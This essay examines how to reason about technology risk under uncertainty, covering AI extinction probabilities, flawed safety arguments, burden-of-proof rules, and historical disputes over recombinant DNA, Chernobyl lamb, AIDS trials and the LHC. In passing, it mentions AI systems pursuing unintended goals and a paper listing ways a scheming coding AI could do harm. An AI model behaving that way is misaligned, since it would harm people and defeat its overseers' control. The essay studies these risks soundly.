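The claim is a case of what John Maynard Keynes called the principle of indifference, though he disliked it. The principle gives several alternatives the same probability if someone has no reason to favour any of them. It works well for a prize behind one of three doors, but badly for a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The chance that a cube's side is under half a foot seems to be 1/2. But those same cubes are also the ones whose faces have an area under a quarter of a square foot, which makes the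 chance seem to be 1/4, and whose volume is under an eighth of a cubic foot, which makes it seem to be 1/8.

Estimates of AI risk have the same problem. Suppose two people treat every outcome they list as equally likely. One lists two outcomes, that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, and would put the chance that it kills everyone at 50%. The other lists three, that it kills everyone, some people or nobody, and would say 33%, despite knowing no more than the first.

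A more careful model doesn't get rid of the difficulty, as Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, showed. He examined a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four protections fail in turn. Technical limits might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful AI might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Grossi asked what someone should conclude who has no idea whether any of these would work:

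| How someone divides the possibilities | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| Four protections, each with a 50% chance of failing | 6.25% |
| The same, but half the methods of oversight work only if AI has harmless goals | 9.4% |
| The same, but a third need AI with harmless goals and a third need a successful ban | 10.4% |
| Four protections, plus one for anything nobody has thought of | 3.1% |
| Four protections, plus four that nobody has thought of | 0.39% |

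All five answers come from saying "50%" whenever the answer is "I don't know", yet the highest is about 27 times the lowest. Grossi concludes that people probably can't put a number, or even a range, on the risk, because nobody knows how many protections are missing from the list.

Commenters in a forum thread, the *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), found another difficulty. Suppose someone who claims to know nothing about bloxors gives each of 100 bloxors an independent 50% chance of being greeblic. She must then be almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic, because the chance of 70 or more is only 0.004%. She can avoid this by treating every total from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Each bloxor still has a 50% chance, but the chance of 70 or more rises to about 31%.

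According to the thread, Alexander later answered that people should be neutral only about elementary statements, not about statements built from others. One commenter asked how anyone could tell that a statement is elementary without understanding its words. "AI will kill everyone" is unlikely to be elementary, since a lot has to happen before it comes true.

A bare "50%" also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose two people each give a coin a 50% chance of heads, one after watching 50 heads in 100 flips and the other after watching none. The next flip is tails. Laplace's method lowers the first person's estimate to 49.5% and the second's to 33%. The second person would have far more to gain by waiting for a few more flips before betting.

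Critics of the principle of indifference often prefer to give a range of probabilities, which could be as wide as 0 to 100%, or none at all. For AI risk, CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* recommends using two numbers, belief and plausibility. Roughly, belief measures how much the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves the claim open. If nobody has any evidence about a claim, its belief is 0% and its plausibility is 100%.

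A range from 0 to 100% describes total ignorance better than 50% does, but it doesn't help Cowen. Someone with that range has no more right to call extinction "a distant possibility" than to call it likely. So although Alexander was wrong about the number, he was right that Cowen needed to argue for his own estimate.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Builders sometimes do have an argument, and it may include a very low estimate of the risk, such as a report's calculation that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that such a figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument might be flawed, and no calculation within it can rule that out. The figure therefore doesn't settle the matter, though readers might think it does, especially if they can't follow the calculation.

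Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the one in a billion chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

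Even a report by competent experts can have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Experts can also use the wrong model in their own field, even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had left out reactions involving one form of lithium.

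Very small probability estimates are the most vulnerable to this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10 to the 40th power, and few human arguments are that reliable. Calling a disaster impossible only sets P(X | A) to zero and leaves the second half of the formula unchanged, so Jensen Huang's "0% chance" needs the same allowance for error.

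The resident could use this formula without learning any hydraulics, and it may look like a way for a critic to win every argument. But she has to put a number on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. With the other figures unchanged, the result depends almost entirely on that number:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
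| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The resident can't choose a row just by saying experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and would want a substantial argument from a builder who set it very low. A critic who sets it high needs one too. The resident has a good argument about the dam, because if the flood calculation is wrong, a larger flood could send water over the wall and into the houses. She would have no such argument about an ornamental pond, even if the paperwork were full of mistakes.

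Some people objected that the formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. *Probing the Improbable* answers that there is no plausible way a dropped pencil could destroy the world, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. A critic therefore has to describe some way the harm could happen, even if she can't say how likely it is.

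Builders can also reduce the uncertainty by giving a second, independent argument for safety. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if both are flawed, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. The engineer could do this by checking the flood estimate against silt from ancient floods.

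The same doubt lowers very high estimates. Suppose a critic's argument gives a 99% chance of disaster, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster would be 10%. Her estimate should be about 81%. So someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone must also be nearly certain of the argument. If a good argument gives a more moderate estimate, such as 10%, a small chance that the argument is wrong will hardly change it.

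### What would justify a delay?

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a government can delay a technology at a cost of 1 unit. A disaster would cost 1,000, and the delay would remove a tenth of the risk, perhaps because engineers would use the time to find faults. If p is the chance of disaster without the delay, the delay is worth:

p × 1/10 × 1,000 = 100p

The expected gain from the delay exceeds the loss of 1 unit when p is above 1%. At 3%, the expected gain is 3 units. Someone who puts p at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% disagree widely about the danger, but in this example both should vote for the delay.

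The risk is only one of the inputs, though, and here is what happens when one of the others changes:

| Change to the example | Delay pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The delay costs 10 | 10% |
| The disaster costs 100,000 | 0.01% |
| The delay removes a hundredth of the risk | 10% |
| The delay increases the risk | Never |

Economists can try to estimate the harm from a delay, such as medicines that arrive a year late. How bad a disaster would be depends partly on values, and above all on whether people count the future generations who would never be born. A critic can have a view on that without knowing how AI works.

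How much of the risk a delay would remove deserves more attention. A delay might not reduce the danger at all, so a critic who wants one because nobody understands the danger has to explain how it would help. Grossi suggests that accidents such as Chernobyl may have left the world with older and less safe reactors by drying up money for nuclear research. He imagines the same thing happening with AI if humanity tries to stop the research after a frightening incident, but a powerful AI arrives anyway and the methods for controlling it are out of date.

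Uncertainty about p also matters. Suppose a minister thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, so delaying is worth 2.55 units, for a net gain of 1.55. Now suppose a quick study would show which figure is right. The minister would then delay only if the risk is 5%, and the average net gain would be 1.8 units after subtracting 0.2 for the study. The study is therefore worth doing, provided it is quick and reliable.

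Perhaps neither side has to prove its case. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), much of the uncertainty about AI will probably last as long as developers build models in the current way, though working out specific paths from a hazard to a harm can reduce it. A government that waits for certainty might not act until after the technology has arrived.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

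The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore the p in calculations like these when it is the probability of human extinction. They made their case in July 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid from the laws of physics and the frequency of small ones. They argue that forecasters of extinction from AI are guessing, because they have no similar cases and no reliable theory.

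The guesses vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In the delay example, the median expert would delay and the median superforecaster wouldn't. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers indistinguishable from zero on the report's chart.

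Track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who knows it too but never says less than 1%, and so overstates any risk below that. A judge using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting the difference. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on elections and still be wrong about the probability of extinction by a factor of a thousand.

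In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) replied that there is relevant history for estimating the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Tokson divides the path to extinction into three steps. People would have to build AI more capable than they are, it would have to pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and it would then have to wipe them out. Machines already beat people at chess, AI systems have already pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and people have driven many less capable species to extinction. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates.

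They can, but multiplying the estimates doesn't make them more reliable. Giving each of the three a 50% chance yields 12.5%, while giving each 20% yields 0.8%. Those results fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold in the delay example, and someone who doesn't know the odds could reasonably arrive at either. Tokson's stronger point is that governments already regulate risks they can't measure precisely, such as pandemics.

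Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argued that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy. They can at least reveal disagreements that vague words hide. Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 10% or one in a million, and a minister deciding whether to impose a delay would want to know which.

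The most damaging reply came from Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, as Narayanan and Kapoor's blog was then called. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, and Englander asked how they could know that. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy would raise it. They might still be right, for reasons like Grossi's about nuclear power, but their claim is also a forecast.

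### Rules for breaking the tie

Narayanan and Kapoor also base the burden of proof on the principle that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They say that people who use high estimates of extinction risk to argue for restrictions must therefore justify those estimates. For the same reason, they examine why forecasters might exaggerate the danger but not why they might underestimate it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) likewise wanted the worriers to make a more convincing case, and thought they were too willing to give power to the state.

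There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Anyone can invent a danger, and a government that could ban things on suspicion would ban too much. Mistakes are also often easy to fix, because people who start selling a bad product can stop. But Tokson points out that reasonable people object to many existing laws, and the principle would invalidate those too. It also works worst for disasters nobody can undo, where the proof of danger might come only from the disaster itself.

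Another rule puts the burden on whoever imposes the risk. Most countries apply a similar rule to medicines, requiring makers to produce evidence of safety before selling them. The rule suits the dam because the profits would go to different people from those who would drown if it failed. Builders are also usually better placed than outsiders to run the tests.

Showing that a technology is safe can be much harder than showing that it is dangerous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas safety research has to provide evidence of what nobody can make it do. Suppose an AI system does something dangerous 3 times in every 1,000 uses. It has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, and if people then use it a million times a day, it will do something dangerous about 3,000 times daily. Passing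 more tests lowers the highest failure rate that is still plausible, but never to zero, so a rule requiring proof of perfect safety would forbid everything.

People often discuss this question in terms of the *precautionary principle*, which has weaker and stronger forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this form, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rejects Alexander's fallacy without requiring anyone to prove that a technology is safe. Stronger forms put that burden on the people who want to go ahead.

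The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong form gives no guidance, because caution carries risks too. Banning a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it would have treated. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and banning it. The same problem arises with the dam if the river already floods. Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to the weak form, and he has defended a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes.

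Tokson proposes that kind of precaution for AI, using a rule called *maximin*, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If unregulated AI could kill everyone and regulation would only make people poorer, maximin favors regulation. But Cowen thinks AI could help with other threats to humanity, and if he is right, the worst outcome of holding it back might also be extinction. The two worst outcomes would then be equally bad, and maximin would not favor either policy. The rule therefore works only for someone who already has some grounds for disregarding the possibility that holding AI back leads to extinction.

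A third kind of rule sets the burden of proof according to what is at stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster, the less it should take for people to heed a warning. It discusses the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to cite either. The delay example follows this rule, and its 1% is the bar a critic has to clear. If the disaster would be a hundred times worse, the bar falls to 0.01%.

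Followed without limit, this reasoning leads to what philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger could stop any project by claiming that it had a one in a trillion chance of causing unimaginably large harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer works only if those probabilities have some basis, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they do. But a critic who can describe how the disaster would happen, in steps that others can examine, has given listeners more to assess than the stranger has.

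Whether a harm can be reversed matters as much as its size. A town can reasonably start filling a reservoir on weaker evidence if it can drain it in a week than if it can never drain it. The builder's evidence should also be stronger when the danger is greater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tries out a method for judging whether developers understand a system well enough to make a decision about it. The paper found it fairly easy to list the ways a scheming AI that writes code could do harm. For a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, it found extreme stakes and much deeper uncertainty.

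This rule is the most sensible of the three, but it's harder to apply. Under the other two, it's clear who loses when nobody can prove anything. To apply this one, people first have to agree roughly how bad the disaster would be and whether they could undo it, and they may not agree.

### Acting on shared ignorance

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. Better defences against hackers, for example, would be useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. They developed this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. There they made reducing uncertainty a goal of policy, favoured resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm), and warned that drastic measures could make things worse.

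Englander accepted the idea of policies that suit many estimates, but asked whether they should also help if the risk is high. The delay example shows why that matters. Suppose there is also a cheap safety measure that costs 0.04 and removes a twentieth of the risk:

| Chance of disaster | Net gain from the cheap measure | Net gain from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.9 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0 |
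| 10% | 4.96 | 9 |

The cheap measure has a net benefit in every row, so people who disagree about the risk could all support it. But if the risk is 10%, a government that adopted only that measure would miss almost half of what the delay could have gained. Choosing only policies that everyone can accept favours the people who think the risk is low.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they still thought the speed of human and organizational change would limit its effects more than technical progress would. They called resilience the most neglected defence and wrote that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they objected to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

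Kapoor and colleagues disagree with more worried people partly about something researchers can measure. In 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that within 2 to 10 years AI would begin improving itself, in a loop that would make arguments about what it can't do irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly by giving AI agents open-ended research to do. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents succeed, both sides will learn something about AI's ability to improve itself before the question of extinction is settled.

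Ignorance about what AI will do counts against confident people on both sides. It doesn't justify a builder's promise that AI will be safe or a critic's prediction that AI will kill everyone. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has objected to the second inference. Ignorance does give both sides a reason to value information and to avoid steps they can't take back.

At the dam, the engineer and the resident might agree to fill the reservoir a third of the way, watch the wall through a wet winter, and keep the gates working in case they have to drain it. They would still have to argue about whether to fill it further, because a wall that holds a third of the water may still fail when the reservoir is full.

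## How have outsiders fared against the builders of earlier technologies?

In 1976 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a choice much like the one about the dam when Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. Biologists disagreed about whether the research could produce something dangerous, and few of the laboratory's neighbours knew any genetics.

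### A review board without geneticists

Mayor Alfred Vellucci and the city council held two public hearings that summer. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes high-school students singing "This Land is Your Land", professors and deans testifying, and a city official dressed as the American flag. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It covered only experiments that needed the two strictest of four containment levels, P3 and P4. The council later extended it by three months.

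It also asked for a review board. A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose its members. Some people had suggested a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a board of biologists and geneticists, since the subject was so complex. Sullivan rejected that too, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds.

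He appointed residents instead. The city's health commissioner chaired the group, and a businessman and former mayor was his deputy. The others were a structural engineer, a nurse, an infectious-disease doctor, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a former councillor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. The City of Cambridge also listed Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on environmental policy at Tufts University. None of them was a geneticist, but several knew more about disease or public health than most residents did.

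Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. Much of the work he assigned was procedural, and most of it didn't require knowing how to splice a gene. Members were to read the new federal guidelines, find out how anyone would check that laboratories followed them, and ask what would happen in an accident such as a fire. They could hire consultants, ask for the laboratory plans and take questions from the public.

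The board recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with some extra rules. In February 1977 the council agreed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went further than the federal guidelines by requiring, for example, that oversight committees include laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and that the people doing the research have safety training. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. Wald told The Harvard Crimson that it had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself".

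Recombinant DNA research has since become routine, and the epidemics that some people feared haven't happened. The biologists who thought the danger small were probably right. The absence of epidemics doesn't show whether the extra rules were useful, since the rules may have prevented some accidents. But scientists who expected a lay board to panic were wrong about this one. Its members read the documents, heard both sides, and allowed the research after delaying some of it by about six months.

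### Three weeks that lasted 26 years

Unlike the Cambridge board, which had to learn biology from other people, the Cumbrian sheep farmers whom Collins and Evans used as an example had knowledge of their own to offer.

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium down on British uplands. The government at first said there was no risk to health. On 13 May its agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. That day an MP complained in Parliament that newspapers had been reporting hot spots for three weeks (Hansard, 1986).

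Hansard also records that in early July a minister freed more than 1,200 Cumbrian farms and other holdings but kept the rest under restriction for another three weeks. He hoped to release more once tests confirmed "the expected fall in radiocaesium levels". The fall took decades on some farms. Grough's *Chernobyl lamb ban still in force 21 years on* (2007) reports that nine Cumbrian farms were still under restriction that year. The Independent reports that the restrictions originally covered 9,700 farms and four million sheep, and that 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria were still restricted after 26 years. The last restrictions ended in 2012, having lasted about 450 times as long as the first announcement had suggested.

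The forecast went wrong because of the soil. Caesium binds to minerals in clay, and plants can then take up little of it. Upland peat contains little clay, so the grass kept absorbing caesium. Nuclear Monitor describes how the sheep ate the grass and recycled the caesium.

The farmers hadn't predicted this. They knew about sheep and how to farm them on those hills. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed them, described a trial in which scientists spread a clay mineral on the ground to bind the caesium, then fenced sheep into plots to compare the results. The farmers said that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences. The scientists went ahead anyway, and later abandoned the trial for much the reason the farmers had given.

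An outside group came close to predicting how long the restrictions would last. In February 1988, a member of the House of Lords asked about a report by landowners in North Wales (Hansard 1988). The report said the restrictions might last 30 years, because only erosion would remove the caesium from soils poor in minerals. The landowners also accused the ministry of secrecy and of failing to consult farmers. They had an advantage over the ministry's first forecasters, since by 1988 everyone could see that the forecast of three weeks was wrong. The landowners may also have got the soil science from a scientist.

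Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* argues that people's response to scientific advice depends mainly on how much they trust the institutions behind it, and that this trust depends on social relationships and identities. A farmer whose livelihood is at stake has good reason to remember who gave the three-week estimate. Some farmers would apparently have preferred the experts to admit they weren't sure. *The science of the lambs*, a chapter on the case, opens with a local farmers' union representative's reaction: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

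The ministry did find a workable way to deal with its mistake. The Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* describe a scheme in which a farmer who wanted to move sheep could have a radiation monitor held against each one. Sheep that passed could be sold for food, while those that failed were marked with dye and stayed under restriction for three months. The scheme replaced a forecast about a whole region with a test of each animal that farmers and officials could both see.

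### Learning enough to argue about drug trials

Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who already had their expertise, AIDS activists in the United States who wanted to change how researchers tested drugs had to acquire theirs. Most of the leading activists began as "science novices", according to *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995).

Mark Harrington had studied German art and film. When he joined the protest group ACT UP, he stayed up one night listing the words he would need to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and "didn't understand a word". After reading them about ten times, she decided that medicine was a subculture like surfing and that she just had to learn the lingo.

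Researchers found some of the AIDS activists worth listening to. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government institute responsible for the trials, told Epstein that some activists had no idea what they were talking about, while others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists. The virologist Douglas Richman remembered Harrington's first lecture, on a virus that can blind people with AIDS, as so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. But he said Harrington later became a "very sophisticated important contributor".

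Their main dispute with researchers was about who could take part in a trial. Researchers often excluded patients who had taken other drugs, because earlier treatment could bias the results. Terry Sutton was going blind and hoped to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight, but he was ineligible because he had already tried another one. His roommate was putting off all treatment so that a good trial would accept him later.

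Activists argued that these rules were spoiling the data they were meant to protect. Desperate patients lied to get into trials, or joined and then secretly took other medicines. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who survive a year from 50% to 70%. If 30% of the comparison group get the drug elsewhere, survival in that group rises to 56%, and the measured benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 14. Researchers would then need about twice as many patients to detect the benefit as reliably.

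AIDS activists joined a dispute that experts on clinical trials were already having. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which try to remove every source of ambiguity, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the messy conditions of ordinary medical practice because doctors will have to use the drug in those conditions. The activists favored pragmatic trials and found allies among doctors and statisticians. Researchers began admitting a wider range of patients and letting them take other medicines. Activists also got full votes on the committees that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs.

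Good arguments were only one reason AIDS activists gained influence. More than 1,000 people protested at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and again at the National Institutes of Health in 1990. Researchers also needed patients to volunteer and follow instructions, and activists could influence whether patients did. Most of the leading activists were well-educated, middle-class white men, and some AIDS patients doubted that these men spoke for them.

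The activists also had to change their minds. At first many of them pressed the FDA to approve drugs faster, then realised that faster approval was little use with so few drugs to approve. Issues in Science and Technology's *AIDS and Objectivity* traces much of the conflict to the drug AZT, which the FDA approved in early 1987. As hopes of a quick cure faded and people argued over how much such drugs helped, some leading activists moved back towards stricter trials because they wanted firmer evidence. Others accused them of being seduced by science. The researchers' case for clean data was stronger than it had seemed in 1989, though their critics were right that patients wouldn't always cooperate.

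### The collider and the black holes

Harrington could test what he had learned against the results of trials, but people who feared the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had no such results to check. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the LHC to smash particles together at record energies. A few critics thought the collisions might make microscopic black holes that would grow until they swallowed the Earth.

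Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traced how physicists answered them. Johnson, a law professor, found that they had changed their main argument twice:

| Year | Why black holes were no danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future could make one | In 2001 physicists calculated that the LHC might make one every second if space has extra dimensions |
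| 2003 | They would evaporate almost immediately | In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, co-wrote a paper calling evaporation "an open question" |
| 2008 | Cosmic rays would already have made them, and certain stars have survived | One astrophysicist disputed this, and got an answer to only part of his case |

Unruh said that the critics had missed his point and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. CERN still wanted an argument that would work even if they didn't evaporate.

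Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC can produce. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, the Earth should have disappeared long ago. But this version of the argument doesn't show that the LHC is safe, because a black hole from a cosmic ray would be travelling so fast that it might go straight through the Earth's atoms, which are mostly empty space. The LHC's particles meet nearly head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so a black hole made there might stay.

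Physicists Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields could slow cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison. The two physicists turned instead to white dwarfs, the compact remains of ordinary stars, and identified eight with the right mass, age and magnetic field. If cosmic rays could make the kind of black hole that critics feared, those black holes should already have destroyed these stars.

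The critics varied a lot. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, admitted that the warning came from "a group almost devoid of credentials in the field". He still calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the LHC reached full energy. A gravity specialist called his argument invalid and inconsistent. Rainer Plaga, the astrophysicist in the table, claimed only that some risk remained, and suggested raising the power gradually. Giddings and Mangano replied to one of Plaga's two arguments within 19 days, and Johnson found no reply to the other.

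Some physicists insulted the critics. John Ellis of CERN called them "nuts" and suggested to colleagues that the best answer was to get the LHC working, which would show within weeks that the safety report was right. A few weeks of operation couldn't have shown that, because Giddings and Mangano had themselves calculated that in some versions of the theory, a black hole could take at least 300,000 years to destroy the Earth. The LHC then ran for nine days before a faulty electrical connection wrecked part of it, and repairs took more than a year.

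### What the courts decided

Critics sued in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

In Hawaii the plaintiffs were Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. They argued that American law required an environmental review because the United States had helped pay for the collider. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) puts the US share at $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled that this involvement was too small to give her jurisdiction. But she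 wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

Wagner appealed. A group of physicists, including two Nobel prizewinners, told the court that the plaintiffs had wrongly implied the group supported them, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009). The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in August 2010, holding in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that a "speculative fear of future harm" doesn't give someone the right to sue. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reports that the judges added that the American government didn't control the collider.

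No court had heard evidence on whether the physics was right. The LHC has been colliding particles at close to its full energy since 2015, so Rössler's five years are long past. That counts against his calculation, but it is weak evidence about a black hole that needs 300,000 years. The white dwarfs are still better evidence for that case.

The physicists were almost certainly right that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. The critics had a better point about how CERN described the evidence. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". Although nobody had found new evidence since, CERN changed this to "no conceivable danger" in its safety report, which relied on their paper, and a committee reviewing the report said the work excluded "any possibility" of danger.

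### How a judge might question physics she can't follow

Johnson wanted courts to hear such cases, but saw that a judge couldn't check the physics. Even Ellis seemed to think that a well-educated physicist from another field might not follow the main paper. A hearing on whether to stop the machine temporarily could come ten days after a lawsuit was filed.

Cost-benefit analysis wouldn't help much either. The judge Richard Posner had tried it for an earlier American collider. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year for ten years, priced extinction at $600 trillion, and found that the project would be a net loss to society of about $100 million. When Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others that seemed just as reasonable, the result was a net gain of $1.1 billion.

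Johnson proposed that judges examine how far the experts deserved to be believed, under four headings:

- **The theory.** A judge would ask how new it is and how fast it is changing. The physicists had replaced their main safety argument twice in nine years.
- **The work.** She would look for places where an error could hide. The data on five of the eight white dwarfs came from a single paper, whose authors couldn't have expected anyone to use it to judge the safety of a collider.
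- **The group.** She would ask whether physicists with doubts felt able to voice them. Lawyers could question them under oath about that.
- **The interests.** She would ask who wrote the safety case. All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked there, and Giddings later held a visiting post. Johnson thought a drug company that relied on such a panel would cause a scandal.

His second heading covers flawed safety arguments again, and he cites Ord and colleagues on it. The last addresses a common defence of the physicists, that people who love their children wouldn't risk destroying the planet. Johnson answered that nobody thought the physicists would do it on purpose, but they might accept a larger risk than other people would. He pointed to a safety study of the American collider, whose authors had written that a chance of disaster below 1 in 5,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".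 After the physicist Adrian Kent objected, they recalculated the limit as 1 in 50,000 and stopped trying to say what risk was acceptable.

A judge can ask all these questions without learning any particle physics. But they would make almost any large scientific project look bad, because big laboratories are usually close-knit, work on new theories and employ most of the people who understand them. Johnson's assessment was "unpromising for CERN", though he thought the odds of disaster were very slim and didn't say whether a court should stop the machine.

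A change of argument is also ambiguous. Johnson saw the changes as retreats, but physicists could fairly call them repairs. When someone found a weakness, physicists looked for an argument without it, and the white dwarf argument covers cases that the earlier ones missed. A judge should worry more about physicists who find a weakness and keep the old argument. The critics should face the same questions, and Rössler would have had trouble with several of them.

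That makes Johnson's questions more suitable for deciding whether to order an independent review than whether to shut a machine down. He quotes the physicist Francesco Calogero's suggestion that one team assess the danger as objectively as possible while another tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous. If the second team had physicists who didn't depend on CERN, Plaga's argument might at least have got an answer.

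An American appeals court went further in 1946, in a case about a coal mine that was removing the underground pillars beneath a mountainside above a railway. Experts were evenly split on whether this was dangerous. The court sided with the railway, writing that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". That principle is stirring but impossible to apply generally, because running a railway also risks lives. It was also much easier to see how a landslide could hit a train than how the LHC could make a black hole that lasted.

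### Where the outsiders did well

In these four disputes, the outsiders were right about some things and wrong, or at least unsupported, about others:

| Dispute | What they did well | What they did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic research in Cambridge | The board asked how laboratories would follow and enforce safety rules | Some residents feared epidemics that haven't happened |
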